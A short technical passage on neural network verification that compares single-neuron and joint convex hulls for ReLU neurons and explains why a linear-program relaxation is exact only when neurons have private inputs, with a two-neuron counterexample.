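A step in the proof suggests that the single-neuron hull would do equally well in these cases. Azuma and colleagues show that the joint hull of such a pair is the two neurons' own hulls, linked through the shared sum. A linear program with the single-neuron hull at each neuron is therefore exact under the same conditions, without semidefinite programming. This works because each neuron's mixture can be adjusted through its private inputs without changing the other's. In the pair y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), neither neuron has a private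 input, and the two hulls together are looser than the joint hull. In a fully connected layer with 100 unstable neurons, each one shares its inputs with the other 99, so the theorem does not apply.
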